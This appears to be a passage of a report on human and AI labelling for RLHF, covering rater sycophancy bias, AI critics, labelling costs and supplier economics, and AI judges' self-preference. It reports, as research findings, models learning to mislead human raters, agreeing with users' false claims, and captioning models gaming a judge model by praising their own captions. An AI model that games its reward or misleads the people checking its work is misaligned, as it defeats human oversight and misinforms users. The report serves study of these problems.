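The differences between datasets suggest that the rater's role matters. Chatbot Arena raters, who judge answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset built with annotators from five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred answers that pushed back. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models, any of which could explain the gap.

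### Confidence, length and style

Raters also reward qualities unrelated to the user's beliefs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers are assertive or long. In one case, a model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Lambert also describes prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the rater's choice.

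Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy. A program can count words or bullet points, and developers can then compare answers of similar length. Detecting sycophancy requires knowing what the user believes and whether the belief is true.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

A model trained on human approval may also become harder to judge. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to check answers from models before and after RLHF. Raters had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters made more mistakes when checking answers from the models trained with it.

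| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

A later review casts serious doubt on these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. The size of the effect under ordinary RLHF is therefore unknown. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead its raters.

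### Changing who rates and what they can check

One proposed remedy is to have different people write the prompts and rate the answers. Someone who wrongly believes that the deadline is 90 days will tend to prefer the answer that repeats the mistake, but a separate rater may not share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separating the roles would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this. Lambert lists it as an open question and notes that in a conversation of several turns, the user would have to wait for somebody else to rate each reply.

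Separation would also leave some of the bias, because raters may favour a supportive answer even if they don't share the user's belief. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants read dilemmas they had not written and imagined themselves as the user, and they still rated the sycophantic replies higher. The online community had judged the same kind of behaviour from outside and found it wrong. This suggests asking raters to judge as outsiders instead of as the user, though none of these studies compared the two instructions.

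When raters share a mistake about facts, giving them sources and more time should help. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment, checking with search and AI tools improved the reward model far more than careful reading did. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the answer key came from people with no time limit, so at least some readers could find the right answers given enough time. But raters cannot use a search engine to settle who was right in a quarrel between friends, so the guidelines for such questions have to state when a reply should challenge the user.

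Developers can also use a gold set to look for shared mistakes, if its answers come from a better source than the raters' consensus. They could include prompts in which a user confidently states something false, then measure the raters' bias directly by counting how many choose the answer that agrees with the user.

### Using AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and points out possible errors for a human rater to check. For the deposit answer, it might report that the law gives 60 days and quote the relevant passage. The rater then only has to check that claim, which is much easier than finding the mistake unaided.

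Suppose raters accept 48% of faulty programs, and a critic finds a real fault in 60% of those. If the raters can confirm every fault it finds, they will accept only 19% of faulty programs. If the critic also reports faults that don't exist, raters who trust it without checking will reject good programs. If its developers trained it on whether people found its criticism convincing, it could learn to exploit the same weaknesses in human judgment as the model it is checking.

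Critics are one method in scalable oversight, which is research on ways to help people supervise AI systems that are hard to check. Other methods split a task into smaller parts, generate test cases for code or have models debate each other. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that only catches obvious mistakes would add little, since raters already catch many of those.

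An AI system that judges or criticises answers can have the same bias as people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a model to write rubrics for them. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also wrote a rubric that rewarded the opposite.

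They then trained a small model with each rubric. For all 20 values, the model trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9% of tests. For 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions, so the risk depends on how a rubric defines its value.

### Correcting the reward and testing for the fault

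If developers cannot remove the bias from the comparisons, they can try to subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement that applies only when the user's belief is false. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

penalty = β ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the deposit example it comes to 0.1, exactly the amount by which the agreeing answer was ahead, and the trained model would accept the false deadline half the time, as it did before training.

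Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. The method needs a program that detects false beliefs and agreement with them. A language model in training could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too, for instance by endorsing a false claim so indirectly that the program fails to detect the endorsement.

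Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest correcting the data instead. Developers would sort comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, then give more weight to those where the claim is invalid and raters chose the response that corrects it. This approach is also untested.

Whichever remedy developers choose, they need a direct test of whether it worked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one called SycoDrift, with 3,298 messages that encourage a model to agree with a doubtful claim. An AI grader compares each reply with notes on whether the claim is valid. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99.

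Across 14 models, the share of replies with inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the share for every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A developer who tests a chatbot without its memory of the user could therefore underestimate the problem, although real profiles may be less detailed than these synthetic ones.

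A direct test covers only the faults that somebody thought to look for. It also requires a reliable judgment of each claim, which is easy to get for a legal deadline but hard to get for a new proof or a long piece of software.

### Tasks beyond the raters' ability

Raters who can't judge an answer must rely on signs such as fluency, confidence or a plausible method. They may all rely on the same signs, and if so, their errors will again be in the same direction. Experts can judge harder answers, but they also have limits. On some of the hardest physics problems, AI models have already found mistakes in the experts' own answer keys.

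In their 2023 survey of RLHF, Casper and colleagues divide its problems into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which need another approach to replace RLHF or compensate for its weakness.

They count mistakes from too little time, attention or care as tractable, along with mistakes by raters who see too little of what a system did, like those who watched the robotic hand on a flat screen. More time or a second camera would help in these cases. They class two other problems with raters as fundamental: people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well, and a model can mislead them into giving approval it hasn't earned. They also class over-optimisation as fundamental, because a reward model is always an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

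For some tasks, the boundary between the two groups can move. A rater who cannot find a bug in a long program may still be able to confirm one that a critic has found, and if a program has a complete set of tests, no rater needs to judge whether it works. The hardest cases are errors that people can neither find nor recognise when somebody points them out.

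## What human labelling costs and how long it takes

Giving raters more time, better tools or expert knowledge makes each judgement more expensive. Having a rater choose between two answers can cost little more than a dollar, while having a specialist write one rubric can cost several hundred. Developers often buy this work from suppliers, which recruit and manage annotators and deliver the results in batches. An order can take months, and annotators spend only part of that time labelling.

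### A contract from start to finish

According to Lambert, a developer buying comparisons first has to find a supplier willing to take the job. Good suppliers have more demand than they can meet and favour customers who are famous or have large budgets, so a newcomer may have to wait. The buyer also needs to read the contract carefully, because the default terms often forbid releasing the results openly.

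The buyer and supplier then agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and hard cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to book annotators weeks ahead. If the model isn't ready by then, the buyer can't simply postpone the work, because the supplier has already planned the annotators' next project.

In Lambert's example of a contract worth about $500,000, the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer checks the data and corrects misunderstandings, and expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. If finding a supplier and agreeing on instructions take three weeks, and the specialists are busy for another three, the last batch arrives twelve weeks after the buyer starts looking for a supplier.

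The model keeps changing while the data is being collected, so each batch should compare answers from a recent version. If the buyer trains a new version in week three that no longer opens its replies with a long apology, week-one comparisons that favoured shorter apologies are of little use for training it. A team that can train on each batch as soon as it arrives can ask the supplier for more useful data the next week. A team without working training and testing software may spend all six weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer wants. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

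Buying written answers is less urgent. Developers use them in the first stage of fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the model's own answers, so the written answers don't become outdated in the same way.

### Which delays money can shorten

A large budget moves the buyer up the queue and pays for more people to work at once. If an order needs 7,500 hours of expert work, 50 experts working 25 hours a week will finish in six weeks, and 100 could finish in three. But somebody has to train and supervise the extra 50 and check their work. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks for AI models. One founder said it was hard to manage experts and control quality, but not that hard to find them. Another said this difficulty was what limited the company's revenue.

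Spending more money saves much less time on steps that have to happen in order. A team can't fix a misleading instruction until annotators have misread it, and it can't tell whether a batch helps until it has trained a model on that batch. If the instructions turn out to be wrong after a week, 100 experts will have produced twice as much unusable work as 50, so it is cheaper to start with a small group and expand once the batches are good.

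Longer working days don't help much either, at least for demanding work. Most of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators reported that their work got much worse after two hours a day.

### A worked budget

Consider two orders, one for 50,000 comparisons and one for 1,000 expert rubrics, about as many as Surge AI used in its experiment.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the comparisons cost $1.30 each. An earlier project had paid its crowd workers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each, and the paper uses the low end. The figure covers only the annotators' pay.

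Each rubric takes four hours. At $45 an hour, a rubric costs $180 and the whole order of 1,000 costs $180,000, which would pay for about 138,000 comparisons. The hourly rate is the starting rate in a job advertisement for writers described in ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on people who train AI.

These are the costs of a first attempt, before review, management and the supplier's margin. The table adds three more assumptions:

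- Two more annotators judge every comparison at the same price, and two more experts spend an hour each reviewing every rubric.
- One fifth of the items fail review, and the supplier pays for replacements, which go through the same review. It therefore needs 1.25 attempts for each item it delivers.
- The supplier keeps a third of the final price for management, software and profit.

| Running total | 50,000 comparisons | 1,000 expert rubrics |
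|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $65,000 | $180,000 |
| With double review | $195,000 | $270,000 |
| With rejected work replaced | $243,750 | $337,500 |
| With the supplier's share | $365,625 | $506,250 |

The final price is $7.31 per comparison, more than five times the starting price, and $506 per rubric, almost three times the starting price. Review adds proportionally more to the price of comparisons because checking one takes as much work as making it, whereas a reviewer can read a rubric in a quarter of the time it took to write. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree would save part of the review cost.

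The price of a rubric depends heavily on the hourly rate and on how much work fails. With lawyers at $400 an hour, the same order would cost $4.5 million. At $45 an hour, each accepted rubric would cost $810 if half failed review. If the buyer throws away the first of six weekly batches, the price of a usable rubric rises from $506 to about $608.

A developer could save the supplier's share, $168,750 for the rubrics, by hiring annotators directly. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. They do this partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training plans secret, but they then have to do the recruiting and checking themselves.

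### What laboratories spend

Figures for the whole market are rough. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates that spending on outside suppliers has reached about $7 billion a year and will pass $100 billion by 2030, but gives no breakdown. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a TIME report from the same year that each leading laboratory was spending roughly $1 billion a year on human data. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, in EconoTimes, cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms.

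More is known about Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and now supplies experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a Mercor financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects a margin of 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors.

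The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article, is a separate source that roughly agrees with these figures. It reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $1.5 billion a year, a little more than two thirds of the $2 billion in yearly revenue Mercor was on course for in June. The average is only about $133 per contractor a day, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, or more than 160 for each contractor being paid.

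Lu gives a range of hourly rates from $15 for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for some experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 or more, but also describes how precarious the work is. A high hourly rate is a poor guide to yearly income if projects keep stopping.

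Many buyers now pay by the task. The tasks often run in a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet app, where a program or a judge model grades the result. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five, because the supplier can't spread its costs over several customers.

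Chinese developers pay similar amounts. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a piece of work.

### Testing whether data earns its price

Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now test each supplier's data by ablation, training a model with the data and again without it, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data brings no gain.

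Huxiu also describes a problem that such tests can uncover, in which an order worth 5 million yuan passes through several layers of subcontractors, leaving only 1.5 to 3 yuan (about 20 to 45 cents) per item. The first 5% of the items are done carefully, and the other 95% are padding. The account relies largely on industry insiders, so it isn't clear how common this is. But a buyer who inspects only the first delivery would miss the padding, which is a good reason to draw random samples from every batch.

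An ablation on a small sample can also mislead. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on different numbers of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A judge model then compared Qwen's summaries with reference summaries.

| Comparisons bought | Cost at $1.30 each | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
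| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Training on $300 worth of this data made the model worse, although training on 12,000 comparisons improved it considerably. The researchers suggest that a little training damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Two other models, which could hardly summarise before training, didn't get worse, but $1,000 worth of data barely helped them. A sample of a few hundred comparisons is therefore more useful for finding wrong labels than for predicting how much the full order will help.

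Paying people does not guarantee good data either. In the same study, one widely used set of human comparisons produced much worse models than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the topics.

### Human data and computing compared

Estimates of whether human data or computing costs more differ mainly because they count different things. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenues of large labelling companies and compared them with the computing costs of six leading models released that year. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing costs.

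This comparison overstates the cost of labelling relative to computing. The revenues cover all customers and projects, including work that never reached a released model. The computing figure covers only the final training run of each of the six models and leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres.

Across a whole company, however, spending on computing is far larger than spending on training tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training tasks and simulated workplaces, while OpenAI's computing for research and development was on course to cost around $19 billion in 2026. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 4% of a year's computing and infrastructure spending, which also includes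 the cost of serving customers.

For small projects, human labelling can easily cost more than computing. Zhu and Kang give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Training it took $360 of computing and about 600 examples, which they estimate would cost $60,000 to produce by hand. They assume $100 per example, but even at $10 each, the examples would cost almost 17 times as much as the computing.

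Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that bad data also wastes the computing spent on it. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times in a training run, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million, for a total of $480. If developers reuse the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400, so a faulty $200 task could waste twelve times its price. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, and a laboratory running its own models may pay much less than $15 per million tokens. But even at a fifth of that price, computing for the five runs would cost $480, which is still more than the task.

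Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write all the text used to train 64 language models. Their estimates range from ten to a thousand times the cost of training the models. Developers avoid this cost because most of the text already existed and they seldom paid its writers. The estimate shows how much pretraining depends on unpaid work, but it doesn't help a team plan a labelling budget.

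### Working conditions and quality

ifeng's report draws on interviews with more than 30 people in the data industry. One of them, Katya, took a job with Mercor writing rubrics after AI had automated much of her work in marketing. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. On a later project she did nearly the same work for $8 an hour less, with harder tasks and no extra time. Almost all the workers described this pattern of rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay.

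Cancellations and turnover are also bad for buyers, because annotators who leave take their knowledge of a project's rules with them, and their replacements have to learn them from scratch. Some suppliers now offer steadier work. Handshake AI, for example, employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu.

Mercor uses a program called Insightful to monitor everything its workers do on their computers and record their hours to the second. Workers may lose pay for time that the program classifies as unproductive. One scriptwriter switched it off while he read the instructions, and again when a task ran over the time limit, then kept working unpaid. His recorded times were therefore shorter than the time he spent. If managers use such records to plan the next project, they will set deadlines that are too short for the work.

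The suppliers say they need monitoring to record hours accurately and to catch people using AI. But pressure can also lead people to use AI. One retail specialist had to write requests that a chatbot couldn't answer. As the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then three and a half, she turned off the monitoring and asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked AI-generated and had it rewrite anything that did.

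This is direct evidence that deadlines can affect quality, but it is one person's account and doesn't show how often this happens. A supplier could measure the effect by randomly assigning annotators different time limits and comparing their error rates on gold items. It would also need to check for AI use, since a chatbot may get the gold items right.

Some labelling exposes workers to distressing material. In 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which wanted to build a filter for such material. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, ended the work eight months early. Poor conditions can therefore interrupt the supply of labels as well as harm workers.

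Security failures can also interrupt labelling. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子's summary. Huxiu reports that the breach exposed four terabytes of data and led to a class action. A leak can also make data less valuable, because rivals may train on tasks that a buyer paid to keep exclusive, and leaked test questions no longer measure how well a model handles questions it hasn't seen.

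### Asking users instead

The developer of a popular chatbot can show some of its millions of users two answers and ask which is better. The developer pays no wages for this, though generating the second answer takes extra computing. The answers come from models already in use, so the developer doesn't have to wait weeks for a supplier to deliver comparisons. Cai and Li point out that users are often better judges than hired annotators, because they know what they wanted and may know the subject well.

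Quality control is difficult because gold items aren't available. Cai and Li's method estimates users' attentiveness from how often they choose the better of two models, but the same rate can have more than one explanation. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time might be fully attentive but comparing models of similar quality, or attentive only 20% of the time when the better model always deserves to win.

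To tell these apart, the developer needs to know how often the better model really gives the better answer. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons, which is cheap but imprecise. If the better model wins 70% of 50 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%. The method also requires the developer to keep showing users answers from a weaker model.

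Filtering out careless users leaves in biases that attentive users share, such as the preference for agreement that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Paid annotators can check for these biases by judging a sample of the same answers with sources available. At the $7.31 per comparison in the budget above, checking 1,000 user comparisons would cost about $7,300.

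## Replacing human labels with AI labels and automatic checks

Chatbot users judge answers without pay. A language model can also judge them for a cent or two per comparison, and for some tasks an ordinary computer program can check the answer at almost no cost. The table lists four arrangements, starting with the one that leaves people the most work.

| Who labels | What people still do | How it tends to fail |
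|---|---|---|
| A model, with people taking the doubtful cases | Label several per cent of the data | Nobody sees the model's confident mistakes |
| A model that follows human examples | Label the examples and a gold set | The model copies faulty examples, or meets cases that no example covers |
| A model alone | Write the instructions | One bias affects every label |
| A program | Write problems, answers and tests | A wrong answer passes an incomplete test |

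### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first use GPT-4o to label every comparison in a dataset. They then train a reward model on these labels and use its scores to find the labels that are probably wrong.

Suppose GPT-4o chose the long deposit answer with the wrong deadline. If the reward model scores that answer far above the short one, the label fits the pattern of the other labels, and the program keeps it. If the reward model scores it far below the short one, the label strongly contradicts the pattern, and the program reverses it. People label the pairs in between, starting near the cut-off for automatic reversal, where GPT-4o makes the most mistakes.

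The program then trains a new reward model on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, each of which it repeats four times to give it more weight. The cycle runs several times on a random quarter of the dataset, and each round uses human labels for 4% of that quarter. The last reward model labels the whole dataset.

With human labels for 6% of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons. At $1.30 each, human labels would cost about $12,600 for 6% of them and $209,000 for the whole set.

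Xu and colleagues also trained a small chatbot with DPO on each kind of label. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the chatbot's answers after DPO to its answers before DPO.

| Labels used for training | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
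| All human labels, after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Checking labels at random helps little because it finds few errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, checking a random 6% of all labels lowers the error rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

The experiment has a serious weakness, which shows in the last two rows. Its "human" labels came from existing datasets, and the researchers had first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of the dialogues and 20% of the summaries. They used the resulting labels as the truth in all the experiments. These labels follow a pattern that one reward model had already learned, so another can match them more easily. Producing them also took a full set of human labels, so the study doesn't show that a team starting without any could manage with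 6% of them.

Real annotators would probably do worse, because the method sends them the hardest pairs. Xu and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to judge, but they did not test this. The result also depends on how the program uses the labels. In a test that began with a weaker model's labels, five rounds raised accuracy on the dialogues from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without repeating the process or filtering out doubtful AI labels, the same amount of human labelling raised it only to 75.8%.

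The method can also miss confident mistakes. If GPT-4o usually prefers long answers, the reward model learns this preference, and the wrong choice in the deposit example looks reliable. People check a sample of the most reliable-looking labels to catch such mistakes, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For HH-RLHF, that is at most 161 pairs, which is enough to notice that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task but probably too few to notice a mistake about one kind of question.

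### Labelling from human examples

People can label only a small set and leave the rest to a model, whose prompt contains the guidelines and some of the labelled examples. A program can pick the examples most similar to each new item. Skywork-Reward-V2 used this method to filter comparisons, and it worked better than AI filtering without examples but not as well as human checking.

Bodner found that plausible errors in the examples make the model less accurate, so the examples need careful checking. The team should also keep some human labels out of the prompt as a gold set and measure the model's accuracy on each type of item separately. A model that is right on 98% of ordinary questions but only 60% of legal ones will score 94% overall if a tenth of the questions are legal. Over 100,000 items, it would get about 4,000 legal questions wrong, and it may well make the same mistake in most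 of them.

### What a fixed budget buys

Developers have let models judge answers on their own since at least 2022, when Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had a model compare answers against written principles. Later studies often used equal numbers of human and AI labels, which ignores the difference in price. Banerjee and colleagues instead spent the same amount of money on each type of label.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to answer users helpfully and to summarise Reddit posts. For the AI-made data, a model with 8 billion parameters played a random character, such as a nurse or a baker, and wrote a request or a post. It then wrote two answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the one it chose most often won. The researchers first fine-tuned each base model on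 the winning answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

An AI-made pair cost about 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, while the researchers assumed that a human comparison cost $1.30. Judging accounted for almost 99% of the AI cost because the judge gave 32 verdicts per pair. With a single verdict, a helpfulness pair would have cost about 0.05 cents.

| Budget | Human comparisons | AI-made helpfulness pairs | AI-made summary pairs |
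|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

A judge model compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. Most of the improvement from AI-made data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and for summaries within the first $100. After that, results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data from one small generator and one judge eventually adds little new information.

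At the same price, human data never produced better models than AI-made data. On helpfulness, models trained on up to $1,000 worth of HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, scored about the same as before training. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from AI-made data, but Olmo did not. On summaries, none of the three models did as well with human data as with AI-made data.

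Mixing the two sources didn't help either. The researchers spent 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human comparisons and the rest on AI-made pairs. AI-made pairs are so cheap that spending 5% of the budget on them bought almost seven helpfulness pairs for every human one. Llama's summaries had win rates of 52% to 56% with the mixes, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best AI-made data. This isn't evidence against sending selected cases to people, because the mixes didn't target human comparisons at cases where the AI labels were weak.

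### How far the comparison holds

The price per human comparison came from an older Anthropic project rather than from the datasets in the experiment, but prices between $1.00 and $1.60 gave the same pattern. At the $7.31 in the worked budget above, the 10,000 comparisons would have cost $73,100 instead of $13,000.

The choice of human data matters more. Models trained on SHP, another widely used dataset, ended up worse than before training in all three model families, so a study that used only SHP would have made human data look useless. SHP infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, which also reflect humor and visibility, whereas the HelpSteer3 annotators compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines.

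An AI judge also scored the results. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. But on summaries they agreed with each other only 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.21), so this was an easy standard to meet. Dataconomy describes a study in which AI models consistently preferred descriptions of products, research papers and films written by other AI models, while people had a much weaker preference. Such a bias could raise the scores of models that had learned from AI-written answers. The judge's instructions for summaries also prioritised brevity, and models trained on AI-made pairs wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data.

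Most importantly, the human and AI-made datasets contained different prompts and answers, so the study compares whole datasets and doesn't show whether a model's judgement of a given pair is as useful as a person's. The first and last rows of Xu and colleagues' table come closer to testing that, because GPT-4o and the annotators judged the same pairs. GPT-4o's labels did 1.8 points worse than the annotators' on dialogues and 0.2 points worse on summaries, differences that could be due to chance. Together, the two studies are fair evidence that AI labels can replace ordinary crowd comparisons for small chatbots. They provide little evidence about expert judgements or much larger models, which may have less to learn from an AI judge.

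### Replacing human image captions

Detailed image captions are expensive because a person has to look closely at each picture and describe it at length. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) replaces these human descriptions with rubrics that models write.

Five models from different developers and families first describe each picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares their captions with one from the small model being trained. It accepts a detail as true if at least three of the five mention it, and writes a rubric with a yes-or-no criterion for each important detail that the small model missed or got wrong. One criterion for a picture of a cake requires the caption to mention the words "24 CARROT CAKE". Criteria for serious errors are worth three points, and those for lesser errors are worth two or one. If a rubric has one criterion of each weight and a new caption meets only the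 three-point and one-point criteria, its reward is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2 + 1), or 0.67.

Preparing rubrics for 50,000 pictures cost about $628, or 1.3 cents each. The researchers estimated that human captions would cost $5 to $10 each, or at least $250,000 in total. During training, a small text-only model used the rubrics to grade captions. Replacing it with a model ten times larger that could also process the pictures barely improved the results. Once a rubric specifies a particular inscription, it is easy to check whether a caption includes it.

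Experts who compared captions without knowing their source chose those from the trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, in 70% of the comparisons that included them. They preferred its captions to those from a 72-billion-parameter model 61% of the time. But the human captions gave more accurate object counts. The three-of-five rule does not protect against a miscount that most of the models share.

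In a second test, the researchers trained new image models on the captions instead of judging the captions directly. They used 3.5 million pictures and changed only the source of the captions. Models trained on captions from RubiCap models averaged about 43.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for those trained on captions from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The RubiCap captions are therefore useful for training, but the researchers did not train a model on human captions for comparison.

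Simpler forms of AI feedback worked poorly. In one experiment, a judge model compared each caption with a reference caption and gave it a single score from 0 to 10. The smaller models learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the picture, with sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The judge rewarded this, but in a separate comparison one such model beat its untrained version only 7.8% of the time. Fixed general criteria, such as whether a caption is clear, also produced almost no improvement. In this case, the specific criteria mattered far more than the size of the judge.

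### Judges that prefer their own answers

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews research in which AI judges favoured answers because of their order, length or emotional tone. Order bias is fairly easy to deal with, since a program can swap the answers and ask the judge again. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to remove.

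Measuring self-preference is difficult because a model's own answer may be better. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used the judge's scores directly. If GPT-4 gave a rival's summary 2 points and its own 3, the rival's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and anything below 0.5 counted as a preference for GPT-4's own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak rival's every time.

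*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the panel ranks it third, the bias is one place. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers by other models from their own family about as much as their own, so a developer gains little by using a related model as the judge instead.

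*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several possible explanations for why a judge prefers its own text. The judge may recognise the text as its own or favour text that is familiar to it. It may also write in the style it rates highly, in which case any judge with the same preferences would share the bias.

Rubrics don't eliminate self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges marked programming answers against separate criteria, and the bias was stronger when they recognised the answers as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on images, along with signs that Qwen models favour one another. This is a reason to be cautious about RubiCap, which used one Qwen model to mark another's captions during training. The expert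 comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on any AI judge.

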